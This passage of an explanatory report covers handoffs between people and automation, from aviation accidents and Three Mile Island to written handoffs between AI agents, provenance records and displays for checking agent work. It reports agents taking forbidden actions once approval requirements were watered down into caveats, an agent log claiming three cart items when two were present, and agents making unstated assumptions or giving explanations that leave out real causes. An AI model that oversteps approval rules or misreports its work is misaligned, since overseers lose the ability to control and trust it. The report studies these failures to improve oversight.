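This gives 60 − 2 × 3 = 54. The first automatic output is 54 + 6 = 60, which is where the operator left the valve. McMillan gives this formula in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?* and considers bumpless transfer essential for every control loop.

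The output starts at 60, but an error of 3 remains, so the stored term grows and the controller gradually moves the valve to bring the process to its setpoint. Many plants avoid this by also changing the setpoint to the current measured value. The error is then zero, the stored term becomes 60, and the controller holds the process where the operator left it.

Engineers use "bumpless" for both arrangements. The engineer whose question McMillan answers estimated that 99 per cent of uses in his plants included the change of setpoint, but McMillan treats it as optional. An operator who expects the controller to hold the present level could therefore be surprised when the controller moves it smoothly toward an old setpoint. *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a course notebook with simulations of a heater, compares the change of setpoint to pressing "set" in a car with cruise control, which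 makes the current speed the target. Degani's car instead returned to a speed he had chosen many miles earlier.

The notebook's controller keeps running during manual operation and follows the operator's setting, so it is always ready to take over, like an incoming mission controller who listens to the audio channels before sitting down. According to the notebook, the process should also be at or near a steady state. If the temperature is still climbing at the switch, matching the outputs prevents a jump, but the current output may still be wrong. A takeover by a person can go wrong in the same way.

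### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The co-pilots received two handoffs within about eight minutes, one from the captain and one from the automation.

The captain left for a rest at about 2:02 UTC, as the aircraft was about to cross a belt of tropical storms. While he was still in the cockpit, the co-pilot who was flying briefed the second co-pilot on the turbulence, the clouds and the radio contacts. The briefing conveyed the necessary information, but the captain left no instructions for crossing the storms and did not respond to the flying co-pilot's wish to climb above the clouds. He had only implied that the flying co-pilot would replace him, and had done so before the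 second co-pilot was awake. The second co-pilot was considerably more experienced and gradually took the lead without anyone saying so.

The BEA thinks the handoff added to the strain on the co-pilot who was flying. He had been given a captain's responsibility without feeling that he had enough information to make the decisions. However, the BEA does not think a more formal briefing would have changed what followed.

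At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, which had been controlling the engines. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The co-pilot said "I have the controls", and his colleague acknowledged it, so at first it was clear who was flying. But the aircraft rolled more than 8 degrees in two seconds, and the co-pilot responded with large movements of the stick, including a strong pull that raised the nose. The aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. In less than a minute it stalled, and it remained stalled until it hit the sea at 2:14:28.

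The automation passed on to the pilots very little of what its computers had detected. The computers stopped flying the aircraft because they detected that the measured speeds had suddenly dropped and no longer agreed. The central warning display listed the consequences, including the loss of the autopilot and autothrust and a change in how the flight controls responded, but no message gave the cause. The display also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots worry about flying too fast when the danger was flying too slowly.

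Even so, a message about the speeds might not have been enough. Both pilots said within seconds that they had lost their speed indications, but neither called for the procedure that applied. The BEA studied other flights that had lost their speed indications in cruise and found that their crews had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre either. The pilots also needed to know what to do next, and the displays did not link the failure to the procedure.

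A takeover can be smooth and still leave the operator badly placed. When the autothrust disconnected, the thrust stayed where it was, so there was no jump. But the autothrust had just reduced thrust to slow the aircraft slightly before the expected turbulence, so the pilot took over with a setting that was suitable only while the aircraft was slowing. The engines were at 84 per cent of their reference speed, and level flight required 95. Thirteen seconds passed before the thrust began to increase.

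Responsibility became less clear as the situation worsened. At 2:11:37 the second co-pilot said "controls to the left" and took over, but the first took control back almost immediately without saying anything. The captain returned seconds later. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything, but this gave him almost nothing to diagnose the problem with. He would have had to ask what had happened and in what order, and the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

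The BEA names several causes, including the pilots' control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall, so the takeover explains only part of the accident. But it shows how much the five steps depend on time. Nobody chose when the takeover would happen, the receiving pilot could not question a computer, and the colleague who should have been watching his flying was reading warning messages.

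### Sharing control

The autopilot and autothrust on flight 447 disconnected together, leaving the crew to fly the aircraft. Woods and Sarter object to such all-or-nothing designs because the operator loses help when the workload is highest. They also argue that while the machine has the whole job, before the operator takes over, it works without using what the operator knows and may handle an unusual situation badly. They report that studies in space operations, electronic troubleshooting and aviation had found that all-or-nothing control was a poor way for people and machines to work together.

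Displaying the machine's reasoning does not solve this, because an operator who sees a flaw in a plan but can correct it only by taking over everything still faces the same choice.

With partial control, the operator can make one set of decisions in detail and leave the rest to the machine, or change the general direction and let the machine work out the steps. For example, an operator who distrusts the level sensor in a heated water tank could set the inlet valve by hand while the controller continues to regulate the temperature, or could lower the target level to leave more room for error. Similarly, the user of an AI agent could rewrite one step of its plan, or forbid changes to one folder, and let it continue with everything else.

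Flight 447 also illustrates the drawbacks of sharing control. After the autopilot disconnected, the flight control computers still helped to hold the aircraft's vertical path, so the pilot hardly needed to move the nose up or down. In roll, however, the aircraft now responded directly to the stick. The pilot had to use the stick differently for pitch and roll, and the BEA suggests that difficulty with this may have contributed to his pulling the nose up. No indication clearly showed which automatic protections remained.

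The flight director, which draws bars on the main display to guide the pilot's stick movements, was also left on after the handoff. The bars disappeared and returned several times by themselves, sometimes in a new mode. Shortly before the main stall warning, they returned in a mode aimed at climbing 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thinks the pilot may have followed them, and questions whether they should have returned automatically.

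Operators can also spend too long trying to redirect automation that they should switch off. Woods and Sarter give the example of a pilot who left automation on when it wasn't following its programmed instructions, hoping to correct it. A shared task therefore needs a display that shows whether the operator or the automation controls each part, and the operator must be able to take over completely. Each additional way of dividing the work gives the operator another state to track, so a designer should offer only a few useful divisions.

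### How requirements become caveats

AI agents usually hand over in writing. One agent reviews a task, another makes a plan and a third carries it out, often without seeing the documents the first agent read. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether constraints survive this process.

They studied constraints that forbid an action until someone resolves a problem. Such a constraint has four fields:

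- **Stop status:** whether the action is forbidden at present.
- **Prerequisite:** what has to happen before it is allowed.
- **Responsible authority:** who can make that happen.
- **Fallback:** what the next agent may do in the meantime.

The tasks involved invented office work, such as sharing documents with outsiders, exporting customer data, changing audit logs and granting exceptions to a policy. Each task came with a goal, a permission rule, an unresolved problem and a short list of possible actions. A reviewing model read everything and identified the problem. A model then wrote the handoff. An executor model chose an action after seeing the handoff, the goal and any deadline or other pressure, but not the full policy. The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations. The reviewer identified the problem correctly in every run, so any later loss came from the handoff.

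In one example, the task was to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. The summary contained details of security controls that were not public and needed approval from a security review. The reviewer noted that the approval was missing, but the handoff described it as a formality to complete afterwards that should not delay sending the summary. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

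This is harder to notice than an omission, because a search of the handoff for "approval" would still return a result. Other handoffs treated an expired exception as a precedent, or replaced a named person's duty with an optional check by the next agent. An earlier agent's doubts can disappear in the same way.

Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of handoff:

| Kind of handoff | Constraint weakened or lost | Executor chose a forbidden action |
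|---|---|---|
| Constraint passed on intact | 0% | 0% |
| Summary in a format meant to keep the fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| A similar past case offered as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| A plan placed ahead of the constraint | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Several summaries in a row | 97.2% | 31.9% |

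Repeated summarising damaged the most constraints, but leaving approval to the next agent led to about twice as many forbidden actions. One possible reason is that a summary with little detail gives the executor little encouragement to proceed, while a handoff that treats approval as something for someone to do later makes proceeding look normal.

The executor's instructions explain part of these results. Sun and colleagues told it to rely on the handoff, stop at an explicit block and proceed despite caveats. Once a requirement had become a caveat, the executor was therefore likely to take a forbidden action. The experiment is better evidence of how easily the requirement changed than of how a cautious agent would respond.

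### Repairing the handoff

Sun and colleagues then ran 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, through two executor set-ups, making 128 runs for each version. Without repair, the executor chose a forbidden action in 85.2 per cent of runs and recognised the constraint in 6.2 per cent. With all four fields restored, it never chose a forbidden action and recognised the constraint in 99.2 per cent of runs.

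When the handoff lacked just the stop status, the executor recognised the constraint in only 40.6 per cent of runs and chose a forbidden action in 7.0 per cent. Leaving out any one of the other fields produced no forbidden actions. In a separate test with newly written handoffs, adding the stop status alone reduced forbidden actions from 81.2 per cent to zero, while adding the prerequisite alone reduced them only to 73.4 per cent.

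The stop status is therefore the main thing that prevents the next action. An agent needs the other fields to do the job properly, because the stop status alone doesn't specify what to wait for, whom to ask or what the agent may do meanwhile.

The full repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the safe fallback, but that change alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the version without the fallback kept the old recommendation and still led to no forbidden actions.

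### A good result from a damaged handoff

In another test, Sun and colleagues kept the same 64 handoffs, 95.3 per cent of which had weakened or lost the constraint, and changed the executor's instructions. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent with a mild reminder to check for authorisation, and to zero with a strict requirement.

The defects in the handoffs didn't show in the final actions because the executor was making up for them, much as the autopilot of China Airlines flight 006 kept the wings nearly level while its margin disappeared. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the six model configurations, never chose a forbidden action in the main experiment, but the constraint lost its force in 22.7 per cent of that model's runs. Such defects cause trouble when another agent later uses the same document without the reminder, or when someone reads it to find out what the rules were.

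A developer should therefore inspect the handoff separately from the outcome, comparing each of the four fields with the original constraint. An authorisation check before the action is still useful because it catches damage nobody has noticed. But the check protects only that action, while repairing the handoff also helps every agent that reads it later.

The tasks were synthetic, with permissions that never changed and no real tools, so the percentages do not estimate how often agents break rules at work. In the chains of several summaries, a single model response simulated all the stages. The rate of forbidden actions in the main experiment ranged from 0 to 58.3 per cent, depending on the model.

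Sun and colleagues measured the damage with a checker that relied partly on the handoff writer's own judgements. Five other models judged 240 handoffs without knowing how each had been produced. Their majority agreed with the checker in 93 per cent of cases on whether the constraint still had force, but in only 65 per cent on whether the handoff preserved the responsible authority. The main finding is therefore fairly secure within these tasks, but the results on responsible authority are not.

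### A sample handoff record

The following record is for an invented task. An AI agent has prepared a customer list for a mailing contractor, who wants it by noon on Friday. The agent has removed duplicates and has not sent anything. The right-hand column gives wording that would turn each requirement into a caveat.

| Field | Entry | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not send the list or any part of it. | "Approval is still outstanding." |
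| Prerequisite | Written approval for this list and this contractor. February's approval does not cover it. | "We had approval for a similar list in February." |
| Responsible authority | The data protection officer. Neither the agent nor the marketing team can approve it. | "Someone should confirm before sending." |
| Fallback | Ask the officer for approval and warn marketing that the list may be late. | "Send it on Friday if nobody objects." |

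Before starting work, the receiving agent should restate the stop and the prerequisite, and the software should check the restatement against the record. When the approval arrives, the agent should change the stop status and attach the approval so that the next reader can see why the restriction was lifted.

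## Recording where information and actions came from

A written handoff is easier to trust when the receiver can check it, for example by opening the approval that lifted a restriction. A provenance record allows the same kind of check on any value on a display and any action by an automated system.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Less heat could leave the reactor, so the pressure in its cooling system rose and a relief valve opened, as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open.

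A light on the control panel went out to show that the control system had sent a valve the signal to close. The operators concluded that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. The plant's owner had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone shut a second valve in the same line, and the reactor core suffered severe damage.

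The official investigation found that the light was one of several causes of the confusion. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which should have suggested a leak, but the operators were used to high readings there. They also relied on the misleading pressurizer level, and nobody had trained them specifically in the dangers of boiling in the reactor.

A label reading "close signal sent" would have been accurate and might have prompted someone to look for other evidence, but it would not have shown whether the valve was closed. Provenance records can show that a measurement is missing, but taking the measurement still requires a sensor. US regulators later required nuclear plants to indicate the position of such valves directly.

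### Four questions about a value

An operator who doubts a value on a display usually needs to know one of four things about it:

| Question | Example | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| Which source did it come from? | On flight 1951, the autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter | A fault on the left does not matter while the right autopilot is on |
| Is it a measurement, a command or an inference? | The Three Mile Island light reflected a command | The valve has closed |
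| How old is it? | Weather images from ground radar reach the cockpit late | The gap in the rain is still there |
| Who or what changed it? | Curry's Boeing 767 pilots found modes they had not selected | The last mode the pilot chose is still active |

The age of data is easy to overlook because an old value looks the same as a new one. Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt (2021), in *Recommended Training Practices to Prepare Pilots to Cope With Information Conflicts*, describe a pilot flying in cloud whose ground radar image shows rain to the left and a clear path ahead. Outside, the sky is darker ahead than to the left. The image updates slowly, so the rain it shows on the left may now be in front of the aircraft. Bliss, Fallon and colleagues (2005), in *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather*, warn that when one screen combines several kinds of weather data, pilots may assume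 that all of it is equally recent.

Inferences can mislead in a similar way. In another example from Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt, a traffic display suddenly warns of an aircraft 100 feet directly below, although air traffic control has mentioned no nearby aircraft. The traffic service has probably mistaken the pilot's own aircraft for a second one. A pilot who treats every symbol as a direct sighting may swerve unnecessarily. Knowing how the service produces its picture lets a pilot suspect the error.

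### A small record in PROV

PROV is a standard way of writing provenance down so that different programs can exchange it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published it in 2013. Its core has three kinds of thing:

- **Entity:** a thing with some fixed features, such as a document, a sensor reading or one version of a file.
- **Activity:** something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as drafting or approving.
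- **Agent:** a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. An AI agent is one example.

Suppose an AI agent drafts a maintenance instruction for a pump, and an engineer approves it. An invented record might contain these items:

| Name | Kind | Details |
|---|---|---|
| `manual_page` | Entity | Pump manual, revision 7, page 112: replace the bearing if vibration exceeds 7 mm/s |
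| `reading` | Entity | 7.8 mm/s, measured by the sensor on pump 2 at 09:40 |
| `draft` | Entity | "Replace the bearing on pump 2 before the next start", 09:52 |
| `instruction` | Entity | The approved version, 10:15 |
| `drafting` | Activity | 09:50 to 09:52 |
| `approval` | Activity | 10:10 to 10:15 |
| `ai_agent` | Agent | The name and version of the AI system |
| `engineer` | Agent | The name of the engineer on duty |

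PROV then connects them with a small set of relations. In simplified form:

```
used(drafting, manual_page)
used(drafting, reading)
wasGeneratedBy(draft, drafting)
wasAssociatedWith(drafting, ai_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(ai_agent, engineer)

used(approval, draft)
wasGeneratedBy(instruction, approval)
wasDerivedFrom(instruction, draft)
wasAssociatedWith(approval, engineer)
```

A technician who doubts the instruction can follow these links backwards. The instruction came from a draft, and the activity that produced the draft used one manual page and one reading. The technician can check the 7 mm/s threshold on the page and look at the sensor to see whether the vibration is still high.

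The reading was 12 minutes old when the AI agent finished the draft and 35 minutes old when the engineer approved it. If someone slowed the pump down at 10:00, the engineer may have approved a repair for a condition that no longer existed. The record links the approval to the draft but not to the reading or the manual page. Either the engineer did not open them, or the software failed to log the access. Either way, the technician has reason not to treat the approval as an independent check of the evidence.

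Because an entity has fixed features, any edit produces a new entity. If the engineer had changed "before the next start" to "within a week", the original draft would still exist, and the two versions would show who made the change.

PROV has no built-in field for the distinction that mattered at Three Mile Island, so a designer has to add a label such as "measured", "commanded" or "inferred", like the one in the sensor reading's entry here. An empty source field should also be labelled "source unknown", because the operator may otherwise take the blank as confirmation. Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt cite a 2015 experiment by Chen and Li in which people responded to a missing piece of information much as they did to one that agreed with the rest.

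### Three uses for the same record

During operation, provenance is a cue. An operator dealing with an alarm may have only seconds, which is too little time to use the full pump record, so the display can show only one or two facts beside the value, such as "command" or "35 min old".

At a handoff, the receiver has only minutes to learn what supports the claims that the next decision depends on. For example, the four-field record for the mailing list could link its stop status to the policy that requires approval, so the receiver can check the policy's original wording.

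After an incident, investigators have months to work and want the complete record, including failed attempts and values nobody looked at. Dekker could reconstruct flight 1951 second by second because the recorders stored data the crew never had a reason to examine.

These needs conflict if one display has to meet them. For *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers went through the logs of 96 tasks performed by web-browsing AI agents and marked each step that someone would need in order to check the agent's answer. Only 297 of 1,177 steps qualified, or about 25 per cent. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages, dead ends and failed attempts, which an investigator may want to see but a user checking an apartment price does not. It is therefore sensible to store the full log and build a separate view of it for each use.

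### Pilots with two conflicting sources

Airline pilots already use information sources of different quality. Many carry an electronic flight bag, usually a tablet with charts, weather and sometimes the positions of other aircraft. Regulators have not certified its software to the same standard as the cockpit's built-in instruments, so the two can show different information.

*An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* surveyed 108 airline, corporate and private pilots about conflicts between information sources. Conflicts over weather were the most common. Most pilots said they had trusted the certified system, citing its accuracy, its reliability, how recent its data were and what they knew about it. These reasons closely match the questions a provenance record answers, but the pilots gave them from memory.

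In *Integrating Uncertified Information from the Electronic Flight Bag into the Aircraft Panel*, Carroll, Rebensky and colleagues (2021) had Boeing 737 pilots fly short simulator scenarios in which the flight bag sometimes contradicted an approved source. The more closely the flight bag's information was integrated into the main panel, the more likely pilots were to notice a conflict and investigate it.

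Pittorie, Nakushian and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a theoretical model of pilot decision making with conflicting information*, examined why the pilots chose one source over the other. Each of the 35 pilots in the experiment had flown six scenarios, three of them with a conflict. In one, the flight bag showed a temporary no-fly area that the controller could not confirm. In another, the collision warning system and the flight bag put the same aircraft in different places. Pittorie and colleagues analysed 62 conflicts that 25 of the pilots had met, using questionnaires and interviews, and sorted the pilots' reasons into groups:

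| Influence on the decision | Comments |
|---|---|
| Training and company procedures | 19 |
| Clarity of the information | 18 |
| Knowledge of how the source works | 15 |
| Risk to safety | 9 |
| Experience with the source | 8 |
| Experience with the situation | 7 |
| Stress or workload | 6 |
| Risk of breaking a rule | 3 |

In seven of the 15 comments about how a source works, pilots said they could not verify its information or accuracy. A provenance display could help with that, but it could do little about the influences described in the 19 comments on training and procedures, because some pilots had learned to use one source and barely considered the other. The counts show what pilots mentioned, not how strongly each influence affected them.

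Some pilots followed the less trusted source because it showed the greater danger. This is often reasonable, because turning away from an aircraft that isn't there takes a little time, while ignoring a real one could be fatal. A label such as "uncertified" should therefore be only one factor in the choice. In an earlier simulator study with 15 crews, Bliss and colleagues similarly found that when the aircraft's own weather radar disagreed with the ground radar image, crews trusted their own radar more but still used the ground image to build up a wider picture.

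Pilots know that whatever is on the tablet is uncertified, so moving its information to the main panel removes a cue to where that information came from. On a shared panel, something else has to mark the difference. Yeh, Jaworski and Chase, in *Pilot Perceptions on the Integration of Electronic Flight Bag Information* (2019), tried a blue strip a quarter of an inch high, labeled "EFB" for electronic flight bag, across the top of the uncertified chart. They explained the strip to 13 two-person crews, who then flew eight scenarios.

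The strip was on screen whenever the chart was on the main panel. Afterwards, ten crews remembered what it meant, but only seven thought it had always been there. One captain had looked at the display and "didn't see it once". Yeh and colleagues suggest that some crews got so used to the strip that they stopped noticing it. This happened within about three hours, so crews might notice a permanent label even less after months of flying. A label that appears or changes only when two sources disagree, or when data pass a certain age, would probably hold their attention better, but Yeh and colleagues did not test one.

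The study also included an unplanned test. The equipment that simulated satellite positioning sometimes showed the aircraft in the wrong place on the chart, and only some crews reported the error.

### Checking an AI agent's work

AI agents usually show their users a trace, a running account of the steps they have taken, often with reasons and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors with such traces. The studies used Magentic-UI, whose agent operates a web browser, and each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

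In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary trace and could step in whenever they liked. Participants and the agent together failed in one of nine attempts at ordering a pizza, five of ten at collecting recipes, and ten of twelve at calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

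The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" display listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with citations and 65 per cent with the specification. Each display was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per task, compared with about six and a half for the others.

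People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of sensible steps encourages this mistake because it shows that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the price there.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features into one display. It listed requirements and assumptions, and clicking on one took the user to the matching step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary trace for four and the new display for the other four. Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the ordinary trace and 77 per cent with the new display. The published averages imply the following counts:

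| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help participants catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants would otherwise have rejected. Those who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, but the sample was so small that the true effect could be zero. The worst result was that participants who missed an error felt more confident.

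One likely reason is the green tick beside each requirement that the agent had apparently met. The researchers wrote these entries by hand from the agent's trace, so if the trace wrongly described a requirement as complete, the display showed a tick, which made the wrong claim more convincing.

*HANSEL* produced a similar pattern with a different design. It picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place, so that the user can explore them and check the answer. Fourteen people judged eight answers, four with this display and four with ordinary source links. Both versions included the full step-by-step log. Correct judgements took an average of 130 seconds with the new display and 168 without it. Accuracy was 82 per cent with the display and 75 per cent without, a difference that chance could explain. Average confidence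 rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. When the agent's answer was wrong, people still failed to submit the right one in about a third of cases.

Both designs mainly save time, which matters because people skip checks that take too long. But higher confidence without a clear gain in accuracy could lead people to check less carefully. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy even without a new display. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced silent defects. When they missed a defect, they were often still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the fault.

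Taking part in a task as it runs may work better than reviewing it afterwards. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that breaks its work into steps which users can inspect and change as it goes. In a study with 16 people, users found errors that the researchers say a later review would have missed. But people often delegate a task so that they can do something else. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, many participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later.

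### What a complete record can leave out

A complete provenance record can still lead back to a bad source. In the pump example, page 112 might describe a different pump model, or the vibration sensor might have come loose. The instruction would then be wrong even though the record was accurate. The technician can use the record to find the sources, but needs knowledge of pumps to judge them.

A list of actions also omits what the agent didn't do. The aquarium offered residents of Washington State a lower price if they ticked a box. The agent assumed that its user lived elsewhere and left the box unticked, so there was no action to log. Only two of the 12 participants noticed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' list of assumptions addresses this gap if the software can identify the assumptions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for that task, which tests whether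 automated monitors can find important choices that an agent made without telling the user, and point to the evidence for them.

The agent's own account needs particular caution. During the pizza task, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Software outside the agent can avoid this kind of error by recording the cart's contents directly. The same distinction between sending a command and confirming its result mattered at Three Mile Island.

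An agent's reasons are harder to record than its results because its explanation for a choice, such as why it picked a supplier, is more text generated by the model and may not describe what caused the choice. Zhang and colleagues cite research that found such mismatches even in highly capable models. Researchers can test for this by running a task with and without a hint, such as a note favouring one answer. If the hint changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a cause. A provenance record should therefore store the agent's stated reasons as claims by the agent, separately from events that other software has observed.

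### Do provenance displays reduce surprises?

There is almost no direct experimental evidence that provenance records help operators notice when automation does something unexpected. A direct test would give operators a system that sometimes departs from their expectations, show provenance to half of them, and count how often and how late each group notices the departures. None of the experiments described here did this. The studies of pilots varied where information appeared or asked why pilots trusted it, and most of the agent studies asked people to judge finished work.

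The closest evidence concerns decisions made just before an agent acts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions. They approved 55.0 per cent of unsafe requests with a plain prompt and 32.5 per cent with a full log, and still approved 24.2 per cent with a history linked to the pending action. The difference between the log and the linked history could be due to chance, so having the history at all seems to matter more than how it is arranged.

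The argument for showing provenance during live operation relies mainly on accidents such as Three Mile Island and flight 1951, where operators lacked a specific fact about a source of information. These accidents are a good reason to display that fact, but we can't tell from them how many operators would have used it.

### Logging duties

Legal requirements deal more with keeping records than with displaying them. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act defines high risk largely by use, such as hiring, credit scoring or the safety of critical infrastructure, so an AI agent that sorts holiday photographs would not normally qualify.

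The logs must make it possible to identify situations where the system may present a risk, monitor it once it is on the market, and follow its operation. For most systems, Article 12 does not list the exact events to record. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Other articles require providers and the organisations using a system to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

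As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as machinery and medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company should check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on either set of dates.

Rules for automated driving come closer to requiring a record of handoffs. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep their lane and speed without the driver's input. It requires a time-stamped log entry whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. After a crash, these entries can help establish whether the car or the driver was in control, but a driver who is unsure while driving has to rely on the dashboard.

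## Showing the operator how uncertain the system is

A driver who is unsure needs to know how likely the car is to need help in the next minute or so. An uncertainty display estimates this for the current situation. An overall figure, such as "right 70 per cent of the time", is less useful because it is the same on a clear road as in thick fog. A designer has to choose what to estimate, how to check the estimates, and how and when to show them.

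### What to estimate

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes an aid for pilots who fly into icing conditions. Ice on the wings or tail makes an aircraft harder to control and can cause it to stall. In a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93 per cent said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, although they cannot see the tail from the cockpit. The proposed aid uses a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to estimate the severity of the icing from changes in how the aircraft flies.

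This estimate can be wrong for several reasons, and each calls for a different response:

| Source of doubt | Example in the icing aid | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | A faulty reading of the force on a control surface | Compare it with another instrument |
| Doubt about the diagnosis | A long downdraft, which can slow the aircraft much as ice does | Look for other signs of ice |
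| Nearness to the edge of competence | A shape of ice missing from the training examples | Ignore the aid and follow the standard icing procedure |

A single percentage combines all three, so the pilot can't tell from it which response is appropriate.

It is hardest to estimate how close a system is to the limits of its competence. In simulations, the network's error exceeded 1 per cent of the difference between a clean and a typically iced aircraft only 0.31 per cent of the time. Bragg and colleagues attributed this mainly to a very accurate model of the forces on the control surfaces, which a real aircraft might not have. Without measurements of those forces, the errors were larger, but they exceeded 10 per cent of that difference only 0.1 per cent of the time. These results are little evidence of how the network would perform with ice that the simulation did not include. Because the network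 was not trained on such ice, it can also report high confidence in a wrong estimate. A designer therefore needs a separate check of whether the current readings resemble the training data. If they don't, the display should show "outside tested conditions" instead of a percentage.

### Two experiments with icing aids

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested what happens when an icing aid is sometimes wrong. Bragg and colleagues describe the experiment, in which 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tail and four had no ice. The experimenters also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when it began and whether the pilot was using the autopilot.

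Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The location matters because the two recoveries are nearly opposite. To recover from a stall caused by ice on the wings, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, but if the ice is on the tail, the pilot pulls back and retracts the flaps. Each display was right 70 per cent of the time.

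| Information from the aid | Frequency of stalls |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

The last two rows combine results from the two displays. In both groups, pilots given wrong information performed worse than pilots with no aid. The drop was largest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

These figures imply that an aid can be right most of the time and still increase stalls overall. If 70 per cent of the information is accurate, the average frequency of stalls is 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89, or about 39 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without the aid. The aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time to match the frequency without it. This is a rough calculation from small groups, and it assumes the frequencies would stay the same if the aid became more reliable. Pilots would probably trust a more reliable aid more, which could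 make its remaining errors more damaging.

Bragg and colleagues conclude that a command display may suit an emergency that demands an immediate response, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They prefer a status display when the pilot has more time or when a wrong action would be very dangerous.

The pilots in that experiment had no indication of which advice was likely to be wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether such an indication would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice. One group of 15 knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 also saw its confidence level at each moment.

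Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is some of the best evidence for uncertainty displays because the pilots were experienced and the main result is based on how they flew rather than what they said about the aid.

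In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) point out that many of the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study reported rejecting all low-confidence advice. This rule works only if such advice is usually wrong. Suppose the ice must be on either the wings or the tail, and low-confidence advice about its location is right 60 per cent of the time. A pilot who always rejects that advice and chooses the other location will be right only 40 per cent of the time. Low confidence should therefore prompt the pilot to look for more evidence.

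### Checking the estimates

A confidence figure is useful only if it is well calibrated. To check this, a designer records the stated confidence and the outcome for many cases, groups the cases by confidence, and compares each group's stated confidence with the share that turned out right. Tatasciore and colleagues built their experiment around advice that was perfectly calibrated. In each block of 100 decisions, the results were:

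| What the participant knows | Stated confidence | Advice that was right |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly confident" | 90% | 45 of 50 |
| "Somewhat confident" | 60% | 30 of 50 |
| Overall reliability only | 75% | 75 of 100 |

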